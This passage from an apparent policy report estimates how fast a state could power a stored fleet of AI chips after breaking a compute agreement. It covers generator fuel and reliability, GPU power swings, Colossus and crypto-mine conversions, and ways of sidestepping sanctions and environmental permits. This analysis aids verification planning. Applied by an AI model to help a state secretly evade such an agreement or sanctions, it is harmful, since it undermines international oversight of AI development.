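| 1,000 MW | 240,000 | 230 | 290 | 220 |

A single high-pressure branch from a major pipeline, about a foot in diameter, can carry the gas for 200 MW. A short branch might take several months to build, and a long one a year or more. The main pipeline also needs spare capacity in winter, when homes burn the most gas. Aeroderivative turbines need gas at several hundred pounds per square inch, so a site on a low-pressure pipe would have to buy compressors. Gas engines can run at much lower pressure.

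Trucks can start delivering fuel sooner than a pipeline can. For 200 MW, an LNG tanker would have to arrive every 25 minutes, day and night. If each round trip took a day, the site would need 58 tankers and their drivers, and twice as many for a two-day trip. Diesel would be easier, because ordinary fuel tankers can carry it and it can be stored in simple tanks. Many turbines can burn either fuel, so a site could start on diesel and switch to gas when the pipeline was ready.

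Supplying a 1,000 MW site by road would take one LNG tanker truck every five minutes for months. Trucking therefore looks practical up to 100 or 200 MW, difficult at 500 and close to impossible at 1,000, unless the site is next to a port or refinery. The larger sites need a pipeline, and if the state has generators but no pipeline, the fuel supply will determine when the chips can be switched on.

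Delivering the fuel is a bigger problem than the quantity needed. The example run on 100,000 H100s used 610,000 MWh, which takes about 6.1 trillion Btu of fuel to generate. Two large LNG ships carry more than that. In diesel, it is about 44 million gallons, or a little over a million barrels, and the United States alone uses nearly 4 million barrels of diesel and similar fuels a day. Before breaking the agreement, a state could store enough diesel for the whole run in a handful of large oil-terminal tanks.

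The fuel would also be affordable. At an assumed $4 per million Btu, gas for the run would cost $24 million. Diesel at $4 a gallon would cost $178 million, still small compared with the chips, which are worth $2.5 billion at $25,000 each. A state in a hurry would have little reason to wait for a better machine just to save fuel, though inefficient machines need more fuel trucks.

### Why 200 MW of load may need 250 MW of machines

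Generators break down and need servicing. Suppose a site needs eight 25 MW turbines to carry the 200 MW load, and each turbine is available 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The next table gives the chance that at least eight are working at a given moment and the expected hours of shortage over 146 days.

| Turbines | Total capacity | Chance of full power | Hours of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
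| 8 | 200 MW | 66% | about 1,180 |
| 9 | 225 MW | 93% | about 250 |
| 10 | 250 MW | 98.8% | about 40 |
| 11 | 275 MW | 99.8% | about 5 |

The operator of a commercial data center that has to stay on would want the eleventh turbine, and perhaps a twelfth. Hot weather adds to the requirement, because a turbine takes in less air by weight and can lose 10 to 20 percent of its output while the cooling equipment draws its highest power. If each 25 MW turbine produces only 21 MW, the site needs ten to carry its load, and two spares bring the total rated capacity to 300 MW.

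A training run can manage with fewer turbines. With only eight, the site would be short of full power a third of the time, but usually by only one turbine's output. Its supply would average 190 MW, or 95 percent of the full amount. If the engineers could reduce the load smoothly, the run would take about 154 days instead of 146. A state that had found eight turbines would therefore lose more time by waiting two months for the ninth and tenth than by starting with eight.

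When a turbine fails, the other seven are already at full power and can't make up the missing 25 MW. They slow down, and within seconds their protection systems may switch them all off. The site has to cut its demand before that happens. Meta already lowers the power limit of every accelerator behind a switchboard when the switchboard's load nears its rating, as Ardestani and colleagues describe. A similar control could respond to a failed turbine, with batteries carrying the load for the seconds or minutes until demand falls.

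Long-term maintenance matters less for a single run of 146 days, or about 3,500 hours. An aeroderivative turbine typically runs about 25,000 hours between major overhauls of its hottest parts. Engines need new oil and spark plugs more often, but a crew can service them one at a time.

Large data centers have enough diesel backup generators to power the whole site, so a state with suitable halls may already own them. But manufacturers rate many of these engines for occasional emergencies, and they may be limited to about 70 percent of that rating when they run continuously. At that limit, 200 MW of backup generators would supply about 140 MW.

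### Swings in demand

Onsite generators also have to follow the power swings caused by thousands of GPUs calculating and pausing together. Each training step may last only a few seconds. If 100,000 H100s drop from 700 to 300 watts each during the pause, demand falls by 40 MW in a fraction of a second and then comes back. A crash or a pause to save the run's progress can cause a larger and longer drop.

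The generators can't change their fuel supply that fast. When demand falls, the excess power speeds up their shafts, and the frequency of the current rises with it. The initial rate is

frequency change per second = grid frequency × change in load ÷ (2 × H × generator capacity)

where H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning shafts could supply the machines' full output. With 250 MW of small turbines, an H of 2 seconds and a 60-hertz system, a 40 MW drop raises the frequency by 2.4 hertz per second. Generators commonly shut down when the frequency is a few hertz off, so the controls have about a second to respond. On a grid with 60,000 MW of generators running and an H of 4 seconds, the same drop raises the frequency by only 0.005 hertz per second. The site's swings can still cause trouble on nearby lines, but they won't disturb the whole system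 much.

Repeated swings in power demand can also damage machines that survive each one. If the training steps repeat at the natural twisting frequency of a turbine's shaft, small pushes add up and the twisting grows.

Engineers have several remedies:

- **Filler calculations.** Meta's practice of keeping the GPUs busy during pauses costs electricity as well as a little speed. If pauses take up a fifth of the time and the filler raises each GPU from 300 to 600 watts, 100,000 GPUs use an extra 6 MW on average, or 3 percent of the site's power. The method needs no new equipment, but it doesn't help when the software itself crashes.
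- **Batteries.** A 40 MW swing that lasts five seconds involves only 56 kilowatt-hours, less than an electric car's battery often holds. The batteries have to deliver it very quickly, however, so the site needs about 40 MW of them. A 50 MW battery that lasts an hour might cost $10 to 20 million and could also cover the failure of a turbine.
- **Flywheels and similar machines.** A heavy spinning mass raises H and so slows the change in frequency. Doubling H from 2 to 4 seconds would halve the rate to 1.2 hertz per second. These machines are large and can take a year or more to arrive.
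- **A weak grid connection.** Even a line that can't carry the whole load can absorb some of the swings, if the grid operator accepts them.

A state in a hurry would probably start by using filler calculations to smooth the swings in power demand, then add batteries as it got them. The swings are unlikely to delay the run by more than a few weeks if engineers plan for them, but a team that ignored them could lose weeks to blackouts and damaged equipment.

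### What changes for a government

A government can take machines that a company would have to buy, but only from places it controls. The United States is in a strong position because GE Vernova builds large turbines in South Carolina, other American companies make small turbines and engines, and the Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. Much of the world's fleet of trailer-mounted generators also seems to be working in American oil fields and data centers.

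China has three large turbine makers, Dongfang Electric, Harbin Electric and Shanghai Electric, which for years relied on foreign partners for their most advanced designs. Dongfang has since developed its own 50 MW turbine, and four of those would supply a 200 MW load. But Cavada ranks China third in demand for gas turbines, after the United States and the Middle East, so Chinese factories may have few turbines to spare. Chinese companies also build diesel and gas engines in large numbers, and for a fleet of a few hundred megawatts, these are probably a faster source of power than new turbines.

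Russia makes 110 and 170 MW turbines, but only a few a year. It has plenty of gas and long experience with smaller turbines for pipelines and ships, so it could probably equip one 200 MW site from existing machines, but equipping several would be harder.

Sanctions would affect states without these industries most. If other countries stopped selling generators when they discovered the breakout, such a state would have only the machines already inside its borders. It could prepare by buying a few hundred megawatts of generators years earlier for an ordinary purpose such as emergency supply. Turbines can also get past sanctions. In 2017, four Siemens turbines sold for a power station in southern Russia turned up in Crimea, where European Union rules prohibited their use.

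Once the machines are in place, sanctions affect a short run less than they affect a national power industry. A utility needs spare parts and the manufacturer's technicians for decades, but a state that had stocked ordinary spares might be able to run the machines for 3,500 hours without outside help. Rented machines are riskier because the owner may be able to withdraw its crews or lock the control system remotely.

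## Case histories: large blocks of power brought on quickly

Companies and governments have sometimes brought large amounts of power into service quickly, and their experience helps check the estimates for turbines and grid connections. The most complete records cover xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which built its Colossus data centers around Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI.

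### Colossus 1

According to Epoch AI, xAI completed the first Colossus cluster, with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. That is how long it took to install the chips, and the full power supply took longer.

The site already had a building, gas and a little electricity. An xAI subsidiary began leasing a former Electrolux factory on March 22, 2024, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit over a later xAI site. MLGW (2025), the city's utility, lists a 16-inch gas main in the road and an existing substation next to the factory.

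The public record has gaps, especially for the first winter. The Southern Environmental Law Center, or SELC (2024), tried several times to get documents about xAI's generators and received nothing relevant. The next table shows what utility records, court papers, press reports and satellite images establish.

| Date | Grid supply | Gas generators (rated) | Batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 7–8 MW | 99–105 MW | None recorded |
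| Early January 2025 | First 150 MW not yet in service | Running, total unknown | Unknown |
| End of March 2025 | Unknown | 421 MW | Unknown |
| May 2025 | 150 MW | About half due to leave | 150 MW |
| May 2026 | Probably 300 MW | 198 MW | About 120 MW |

For the first summer, Data Center Dynamics lists 7 MW from the grid, 14 mobile generators of 2.5 MW each from the rental company VoltaGrid, and four 16 MW turbines. The NAACP counts 16 machines with about 105 MW. With the grid supply included, these counts give xAI 106 to 113 MW at the end of August. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100s need 174 to 203 MW, so xAI had enough to run only 52 to 65 percent of them at full power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* dates the start of the first cluster to September, and more generators may have arrived by then. But no public record shows that all the chips had full power after 122 days.

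The grid connection came much later. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies the city's utility, approved the power agreement in November 2024. LPM (2024) gives TVA's record demand as 34,577 MW, so 150 MW for xAI was less than half a percent of the system's peak. The delay came from the local connection, which required a study, line upgrades and a new substation. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the first 150 MW was not yet in service. By May 5, MLGW was supplying it, with 142 MW through the new substation and 8 MW through the old one. The 150 MW therefore took at most 409 days (about 13 months) from the start of the lease, similar to the time taken for the 147 MW at Abilene.

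Mobile turbines made up the shortfall in power. The NAACP alleges that xAI had 35 of them by the end of March 2025. In May, the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that the turbines used for the first phase of GPUs would be removed, while about half of the operating turbines would stay to power the second phase (*Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*). MLGW expected to deliver another 150 MW by December 2025 if TVA agreed. Cleanview concludes from satellite images that the second substation is complete.

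The batteries don't add to the long-run supply, because something else has to charge them. They power the site during outages and grid shortages, which matters because xAI has agreed to cut its grid use when demand is high. Their total power output is uncertain. Cleanview lists 168 Tesla Megapacks with 324 MW in May 2025, but 119 units with about 120 MW a year later. It appears to have assumed about 1.9 MW per unit in the first case and 1 MW in the second. At 1 MW each, the 168 units would total 168 MW, close to the Chamber's figure of 150 MW.

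### Colossus 2

xAI used onsite generation at its second site from the start, and on a much larger scale. By May 2025 it had secured a large existing building in Memphis, near the Mississippi border, and had talked with MLGW about drawing 260 MW to 1.1 GW from the grid. It had not submitted a final request, so MLGW was not studying one. In July, an xAI subsidiary bought a former Duke Energy power plant site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI put its turbines there and ran power lines to the data center.

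This buildup is better documented because xAI's consultants reported the turbines to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality by email, and the NAACP attached those emails to its complaint.

| Date | Turbines on site | Rated capacity | Turbines running |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | 39–50 MW | Unknown |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | 355–400 MW | At least 9 |
| November 5, 2025 | 18 | 355–400 MW | 17, according to the consultants |
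| December 11, 2025 | 18 | 355–400 MW | 18, according to the consultants |
| January 3, 2026 | 27 | 495–566 MW | Unknown |
| Mid-May 2026 | About 59 | About 1,300 MW | Unknown |
| End of July 2026 | 69 | About 1,500 MW | Unknown |

The ranges come from two sets of ratings. The consultants' total of 400.5 MW for the first 18 turbines fits ratings of 16.5, 25 and 35 MW for the three models. The NAACP uses lower ratings of 13 MW for the smallest model and 22 to 25 MW for the others. The October count of running turbines comes from a thermal camera on an aircraft, which could show that a turbine was hot but not how much power it produced. Cleanview took the May figures from satellite images. The July capacity assumes that the last ten turbines were average in size.

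At first, the machines came largely from rental fleets. Cleanview reports that Solaris, the mobile-power company, had committed about 1,140 MW to xAI, or 67 percent of its order book. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion.

Turbines delivered on trailers still needed site work. At Southaven, xAI laid concrete pads and gas lines and installed at least ten transformers. Nine turbines were due by December 18, 2025, but the consultants said they would not run until their pollution controls were fitted, and some controls were still unfinished on January 8, 2026. A state that ignored air pollution could have started those turbines sooner.

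By late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the facility would draw 1,135 to 1,324 MW. The estimated capacity of the 69 turbines was 15 to 34 percent higher, roughly the margin that the earlier reliability calculation suggests for a site without grid power, before any allowance for hot weather.

### The dispute over unpermitted turbines

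A company normally needs an air permit before it builds a power plant of this size. xAI instead relied on exemptions for temporary equipment in both states. Tennessee officials said turbines could run for up to 364 days without a permit (Fortune, 2025), but the SELC denied that such an exemption existed. In July 2025, the county granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*, xAI removed the other 20.

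In Mississippi, xAI wrote to the state regulator about its plans on July 25, 2025. Four days later it got an exemption, on the condition that each turbine stay on its trailer and leave within twelve months. The lawsuit depends on whether a trailer makes a turbine mobile. Under the federal rules that the NAACP cites, a turbine is stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if mounted on a vehicle. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, says the federal Environmental Protection Agency has ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run.

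The NAACP sued in April 2026 and asked for an emergency injunction in May. xAI responded that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. In July, it agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69, starting in August 2026 and finishing by July 2027 (Engadget, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). The company said it had shut down 11 by the end of August (Bennett 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). A permitted plant with 41 permanent turbines and about 1.2 GW of capacity will replace them. The state permit board upheld that permit after a hearing in November (Ireland 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

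The federal government tried to end the lawsuit, citing national security, but Judge Debra Brown refused in October. On October 30 she also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss and found that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air rules (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). She had not yet ruled on the injunction. The Mississippi regulator says the decision does not bind it, and at the end of November the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

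The possible fines, at most $124,426 per day of violation, are small compared with the value of the power. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for computing at the two Colossus sites. Even if the court counted each of the 69 turbines separately, the maximum fine would be about a fifth of that revenue. The lawsuit had run for more than six months without a court order to stop a turbine, so environmental law would be a weak obstacle to a government that itself wanted the power.

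### Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, relied more on the grid. After the first 147 MW, its developer, Crusoe, added more buildings and an onsite gas plant of about 360 MW, which it described mainly as backup. Construction began in mid-2024, and Crusoe aimed to reach 1.2 GW in 2026. By late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated 824 MW of IT power, which implies about 1.0 to 1.15 GW for the facility. That is an average of 34 to 40 MW a month over 29 months. The builders also had to put up the halls, so the power equipment alone might have gone in faster.

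### Governments in an emergency

Governments have also had to find power quickly after disasters and shortages. The figures below are rounded from public totals and less exact than the turbine counts at Southaven.

Tokyo Electric Power lost about 21 GW, or 40 percent of its generating capacity, in the earthquake of March 11, 2011. The company repaired damaged power stations and installed new gas turbines at existing ones. Two turbines of 334 MW each at Chiba, near Tokyo, were in service by about September. The government got a quicker result by ordering large customers to cut their peak use by 15 percent from July 1, less than four months after the earthquake. The company's summer peak fell from about 60 GW in 2010 to 49 GW in 2011, although voluntary savings, milder weather and a weaker economy accounted for part of the drop. A state could use the same kind of order to free power for AI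 chips.

Egypt's emergency program added about 3.6 GW in roughly eight months, before the end of summer 2015. GE supplied most of it, with 46 turbines totaling about 2.6 GW. Egypt placed many of the machines at power stations that already had grid connections. It was short of gas, so it leased a floating terminal to import LNG. A larger program of new power stations with Siemens equipment added 14.4 GW, but took from June 2015 to mid-2018.

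The main problem in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in September 2017 was wrecked power lines rather than a lack of generation. The US Army Corps of Engineers had 50 MW of mobile turbines running at the Palo Seco power station within about six weeks, but some customers waited about eleven months for electricity. After Hurricane Fiona in 2022, federal agencies paid for another 350 MW of temporary turbines at two existing power stations. The turbines started up nine to twelve months after the storm. They can be installed in weeks, so most of that time presumably went to deciding, contracting and finding them.

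During a long electricity shortage, Ghana signed a contract with Karpowership in 2014 for power ships. The first ship, with a capacity of 225 MW, began supplying power about 18 months later. A ship that is ready to sail can start supplying power much sooner. Ecuador signed a contract for 100 MW in August 2024 and was receiving the power in September.

### The fastest rates, and how typical they are

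The next table compares the average speeds.

| Case | Capacity | Time | MW per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first generators | 105 MW | 157 days from the lease | 20 |
| Colossus 1, generators to March 2025 | 421 MW | 374 days from the lease | 34 |
| Colossus 1, first grid supply | 150 MW | At most 409 days from the lease | At least 11 |
| Colossus 2, first 17 turbines running | 329–366 MW | 103 days from the email to the regulator | 97–108 |
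| Colossus 2, turbines on site in May 2026 | 1,300 MW | 292 days from the same email | 135 |
| Japan, two turbines at Chiba | 668 MW | About 6 months | About 110 |
| Egypt, emergency program | 3,600 MW | About 8 months | About 450 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 50 MW | About 6 weeks | About 35 |
| Puerto Rico, after Fiona | 350 MW | About 12 months | About 30 |
| Ghana, first power ship | 225 MW | About 18 months | About 13 |

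The fastest well-documented rate of adding power at a single AI site is about 100 MW a month, for a block of about 350 MW. That figure is based on the consultants' statement that 17 turbines were operating by November 5, 2025. The nine turbines seen running a few days earlier had a combined capacity of about 160 MW, so the independently observed rate was only about 50 MW a month. The satellite counts suggest that xAI later added capacity faster, at 170 to 190 MW a month between January and mid-May 2026, but they don't show when the new turbines began to run. Egypt's rate was several times higher because it worked at many sites at once.

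These rates also depend on the starting date. Three turbines were at Southaven a week after xAI wrote to the regulator, so xAI must have arranged for them earlier. If the count starts in early May 2025, when xAI already had the building for the data center, the first 17 turbines took six months and the rate drops to 55 to 60 MW a month.

Successful projects also get more attention than failed ones, so a list of power projects that made headlines for their speed would leave out failures such as Karpowership's project in South Africa. In 2021, the country chose the company to supply 1,220 MW from power ships as part of an emergency program. Lawsuits and environmental objections followed, and three years later the ships had supplied no power.

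xAI had other advantages that a state might lack. It began each time with an existing building and could pay whatever the machines cost. It also started in 2024, when turbines were easier to get than they are now. The shortage did not stop it from adding about 30 turbines in the first months of 2026, but a single buyer had by then tied up much of the mobile fleet. A second buyer in the same market would probably have moved more slowly.

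## Company records: turning cryptocurrency mines and other powered sites into AI data centers

xAI found empty buildings and brought in most of the electricity. Bitcoin miners who turn to AI start with the electricity and lack a suitable building. Since 2024, several mining companies have leased their sites to AI firms. Their shares trade on stock exchanges, so they regularly tell investors how many megawatts they have promised and delivered.

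The Bitcoin network pays whoever first finds a number that passes a certain test, and miners run machines that make trillions of guesses a second. The chips in these machines can do nothing else, so a state that took over a mine would have to replace them with its own accelerators.

### What a mine offers and what it lacks

A large cryptocurrency mine has a live grid connection, a substation and the right to draw its full power day and night. By the earlier estimate, an ordinary applicant waits three to four and a half years for these. Mines usually have spare land too. The analyst Brett Knoblauch told Fortune (2025) that AI firms want mines because "the only place where you can get power and size is the miners."

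Much of the rest is unsuitable for AI:

- Many mines are simple sheds, with fans that pull in outside air and blow the heat out the other side. Mining machines tolerate dust and summer heat that would damage AI servers or slow them down.
- A mining machine draws 3 to 4 kilowatts and sits on an open shelf. A GB300 rack concentrates 135 kilowatts in one cabinet.
- Mines have little or no backup power, because a miner loses only a few minutes' income when a machine stops.
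- Mining needs very little data, so the site may have only a thin internet connection.

A mine's low-bandwidth connection would be enough if the state did the whole training run at one site. A text dataset of 30 trillion tokens, at 4 bytes each, is 120 terabytes. A modest link of 1 gigabit per second would deliver it in 11 days, or a truck could bring it on disks. Training also requires a fast network between the accelerators, which no mine has, so the state would have to supply one.

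A converted mine also supports fewer megawatts of computing than before, because a data center has to reserve enough power for cooling on the hottest day and miners use little power for cooling. In 2024, Core Scientific, then one of the largest American miners, expected 700 MW of its grid supply to yield 500 MW for AI equipment. The ratio of grid supply to usable power, 1.4, equals the peak PUE that Epoch AI assumes for smaller operators. At that ratio, a 100 MW mine would power about 70 MW of IT equipment, or 48,000 H100s.

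### The steps of a conversion

The times in the next table are rough estimates for a commercial project of 50 to 100 MW. Several steps overlap, so the whole job takes about 9 to 20 months.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Design the halls and order equipment | 2–6 months, longer for scarce items |
| Remove the mining machines | 1–4 weeks |
| Seal, strengthen or replace the building | 2–8 months |
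| Install power distribution, batteries and generators | 3–9 months |
| Install cooling | 3–8 months |
| Install racks, accelerators and network | 1–3 months |
| Test everything under load | 1–3 months |

A site can have power well before its chips can use it. In March 2026, Core Scientific had about 350 MW energized but was billing for only about 200 MW, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By the end of June it was billing for 395 MW, so going from live power to billing took up to four months.

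### Core Scientific's mines

In June 2024, Core Scientific agreed to convert about 200 MW of capacity for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, and planned to have it ready in the first half of 2025. CoreWeave soon took up options for more, and Core Scientific (2024) scheduled another 70 MW for the second half of 2025 and 112 MW for the first half of 2026. The total later reached 590 MW.

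MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports that the company was billing for only 120 MW at the start of 2026 and expected to deliver the last 100 MW by early 2027. The first 200 MW therefore took until about March 2026, about eight months later than originally planned. The pace then improved. At the end of September, the company was billing for 485 MW across five campuses, so it had added about 40 MW a month since January (Core Scientific, 2026). By comparison, xAI's turbines at Southaven came into use at 50 to 100 MW a month.

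The largest of these sites is in Denton, Texas. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists a $635 million project to convert the mining buildings between November 2024 and the end of December 2025. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) dates the first 8 MW of AI computing to the end of May 2025, seven months after work began. The site had 67 MW by the end of 2025 and 262 MW in July 2026, 20 months after work began.

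Rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete and caused about 60 days of the delay, according to TheEnergyMag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). Swapping machines alone would not have required much concrete. TheEnergyMag's *Core Converts Denton Bitcoin Mine to HPC, Secures Expansion Capacity* (2024) reports that Core Scientific also enlarged the site from 31 to 78 acres and its power supply from 297 to 394 MW. Denton was therefore partly a new data center beside an old mine. In November 2025, CoreWeave's chief executive told investors that a developer he did not name was behind schedule and that the customer had accepted later delivery (Fortune, 2025).

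The building for an eighth data hall at Denton already stands. The contractor planned to finish the interior in nine months, from September 2026 to the end of May 2027, at a cost of $110 million. Epoch AI expects the hall to add 20 MW, so the work would cost about $5.5 million per megawatt.

The smaller mine at Marble, North Carolina, took about as long as Denton. It had a capacity of 104 MW and started switching to AI in August 2024, according to the Cherokee Scout, a local newspaper. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026) records 37 MW delivered by March 2026 and the full 65 MW in May, 21 months after the switch began. The time a conversion takes seems to depend less on the mine's size than on how much of it the owner rebuilds.

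### IREN's retrofits and new halls

IREN, an Australian company that mined Bitcoin in Canada and Texas, has done both kinds of work. In British Columbia, it kept its buildings and replaced the machines inside. In a transcript from Equibles, the company describes removing mining chips from its data centers and installing GPUs. At Prince George, IREN finished preparing the halls before all the GPUs had arrived.

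IREN's *Prince George* lists 50 MW of capacity, an average PUE of 1.1 and room for more than 23,000 air-cooled B200 and B300 GPUs, in eight-GPU servers and racks of up to 70 kW. By the earlier formula, 23,000 B300s would draw 50 MW at that PUE, so the company's figures are plausible. The site also shows that a former mine with air cooling can support quite recent chips. On an investor call in February 2026, IREN said that large customers were taking more interest in air-cooled GPUs because they could deploy them faster (StatementDog's *IREN Ltd (IREN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*).

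IREN built new liquid-cooled halls at its mine in Childress, Texas, using the mine's grid connection. In May 2025, it planned to deliver the first, the 50 MW Horizon 1, by the end of that year (MarketBeat, 2025). The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft received it in August 2026, about eight months late. The site already had power, so some other part of the project must have determined the delivery date.

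A state with H100s or eight-GPU B300 servers could follow the Prince George method, which probably takes three to six months. For GB200 or GB300 racks, it would need either liquid cooling or cooling racks like those Meta installed in its air-cooled halls.

### New buildings on a mine's connection

TeraWulf has mostly built new halls next to its mine at Lake Mariner, in New York State. Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* dates the land clearing for the first large hall to October 2024 and its opening to October 2025. TeraWulf (2025) reported delivering that hall in the third quarter, so the hall took about a year to build. Later halls are much larger. TeraWulf (2026) reported 102 MW in use by July 2026 and another 336 MW under construction, at $8 to 10 million per megawatt of IT power.

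The Block's *TeraWulf's HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining* reports that the estimated cost had risen from $8.6 million to $9.1 million per megawatt. TeraWulf then expected the fourth hall to begin earning rent in late September, but later moved this to the last quarter of the year (TeraWulf, 2026). The fifth hall was also delayed. In February, the company expected to energize it by the end of 2026. Epoch AI (2026) judged this optimistic and predicted full operation around the end of March 2027. TeraWulf now expects to start delivering the hall in early 2027.

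The records for two other companies are less complete. In September 2025, Cipher signed a lease for 168 MW at Barber Lake in Texas. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the company first earned rent from AI computing in the third quarter of 2026, about a year later. Galaxy leased 526 MW at its Helios mine in Texas to CoreWeave in stages from March 2025, and planned the first deliveries for the first half of 2026. Galaxy's financing implies a cost of about $13 million per megawatt for the first 133 MW.

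| Site | Type of work | IT power | Start | First delivery | Full delivery | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton | Converted and enlarged mine | 262 MW | Work, Nov 2024 | May 2025 | July 2026 | $2.4 million* |
| Marble | Converted mine | 65 MW | Agreement, June 2024 | By March 2026 | May 2026 | – |
| Helios | Converted mine and new halls | 526 MW | Lease, March 2025 | Early 2026 (planned) | 2027 or later (planned) | About $13 million |
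| Childress, Horizon 1 | New hall | 50 MW | Work, by May 2025 | August 2026 | August 2026 | – |
| Lake Mariner, first hall | New hall | About 20 MW | Work, Oct 2024 | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 | – |
| Lake Mariner, third to fifth halls | New halls | 357 MW | Lease, August 2025 | Mid-2026 | 2027 (planned) | $8–10 million |
| Barber Lake | New halls | 168 MW | Lease, Sept 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | – | – |

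The figure marked with an asterisk is the Texas project record's $635 million divided by 262 MW, and it probably leaves out much of the cooling and electrical equipment. Core Scientific expects to pay $11 to 12 million per megawatt for its next group of data centers, which it will lease to the chipmaker AMD. At $9 million per megawatt, halls for 100,000 H100s would cost about $1.3 billion, roughly half the value of the chips.

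New halls took 12 to 15 months or more, and the two large conversions took about 20 months. A commercial conversion is therefore not clearly faster than a new building on the same power connection, unless the owner can keep the old building mostly as it is.

### How much mining power there is

Bitcoin mining used 138 million MWh a year, or about 0.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to a 2025 estimate from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. That is an average of about 16 GW. The researchers can't meter the machines, so they calculate consumption from the network's total computing rate and the efficiency of the machines that miners probably use.

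The next table splits the 16 GW among countries, using rough industry estimates of their shares from late 2025. The last column assumes that 70 percent of the power reaches IT equipment.

| Country | Share of mining | Average power | H100s it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38% | 6 GW | 2.9 million |
| Russia | 16% | 2.6 GW | 1.3 million |
| China | 14% | 2.2 GW | 1.1 million |
| All others | 32% | 5 GW | 2.5 million |

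The US Energy Information Administration estimated in 2024 that cryptocurrency mining used 0.6 to 2.3 percent of the country's electricity. It identified 137 mines, and the 101 for which it had figures could draw a total of 10.3 GW at full power. This is more than the 6 GW in the table partly because many mines shut down when electricity is expensive.

The average American mine in that group could draw about 100 MW. If half of the 101 mines were below 50 MW, the larger ones would still account for at least three quarters of the group's total power. Mines elsewhere are probably smaller, so perhaps half to two thirds of the world's mining power, or 8 to 11 GW, is in sites above 50 MW.

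China hosted most of the world's cryptocurrency mining until it banned it in 2021. The Cambridge data show no Chinese mining in July and August of that year, then about 22 percent of the world total in September. Miners had presumably hidden their locations behind foreign internet addresses until they thought it was safe to stop. Since they are breaking the law, most probably use small sites, such as corners of industrial parks or sheds beside hydroelectric dams. The Chinese government could find and seize these sites, but would gain few power connections large enough for a training cluster. With Ascend 910Cs, 2.2 GW would support only about 700,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents.

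The number of mines is also falling as companies convert them. Core Scientific expected to stop mining by the end of 2026. Its former mines now hold AI halls, and if an agreement emptied those halls, they would be even more useful to a stored fleet than mines.

### Aluminum smelters and old power stations

An aluminum smelter makes metal by passing a strong electric current through molten salt. It draws hundreds of megawatts day and night, much like a training cluster, so a closed smelter often leaves behind high-capacity power lines and a substation. A data center has little use for the smelter's power-conversion equipment or its long buildings full of smelting pots.

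TeraWulf bought a closed smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, from Century Aluminum in early 2026 for about $200 million in cash. The site has a live substation, about 480 MW of grid power and more than 250 acres to build on. That summer, Anthropic leased 401 MW of IT power there for 20 years. TeraWulf first expected to deliver it between the second half of 2027 and early 2028, but by November it had moved the schedule to between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028. The first hall should open about 21 months after the purchase.

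TeraWulf's Muskie site, also in Kentucky, had no such connection. The company bought it in May 2026 and expects the first grid power in the last quarter of 2028, about 30 months later. Compared with Muskie, the live substation at Hawesville seems to save only around nine months, because the halls at Hawesville take well over a year to build.

An existing power connection doesn't always make a project quick. TeraWulf is also buying a working power station at Morgantown, Maryland, but doesn't expect a data center there until 2030. At Lake Hawkeye, a former industrial site in New York with electrical equipment in place, it expects to start around 2029. Commercial developers schedule such sites around permits, finance and customers, and a government could move faster on all three.

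Cryptocurrency mining companies have used smelter sites for longer than AI firms have. Riot Platforms runs a large cryptocurrency mine at Rockdale, Texas, near a smelter that Alcoa closed in 2008. In January 2026, Riot agreed to convert part of an existing building for AMD and planned to deliver all 25 MW by May, at about $3.6 million per megawatt. Riot's four-month schedule was much shorter than the time Core Scientific needed, but the project was small and the date was only a plan.

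A government could also close a working smelter. This would free up its power within hours, but the metal in the pots would solidify, and restarting the pots could take months. The government would still have to build data halls, so it would gain little by closing the smelter before the halls were nearly ready.

### AI halls without their chips

An agreement might require the owner of an AI data center to remove the accelerators but leave the building, power and cooling in place. Such a site would be the fastest place to bring a stored fleet into use, because it would need none of the slow steps in the conversion table. Workers would only have to bring back the racks, connect the cables and pipes, check for leaks and test the cluster.

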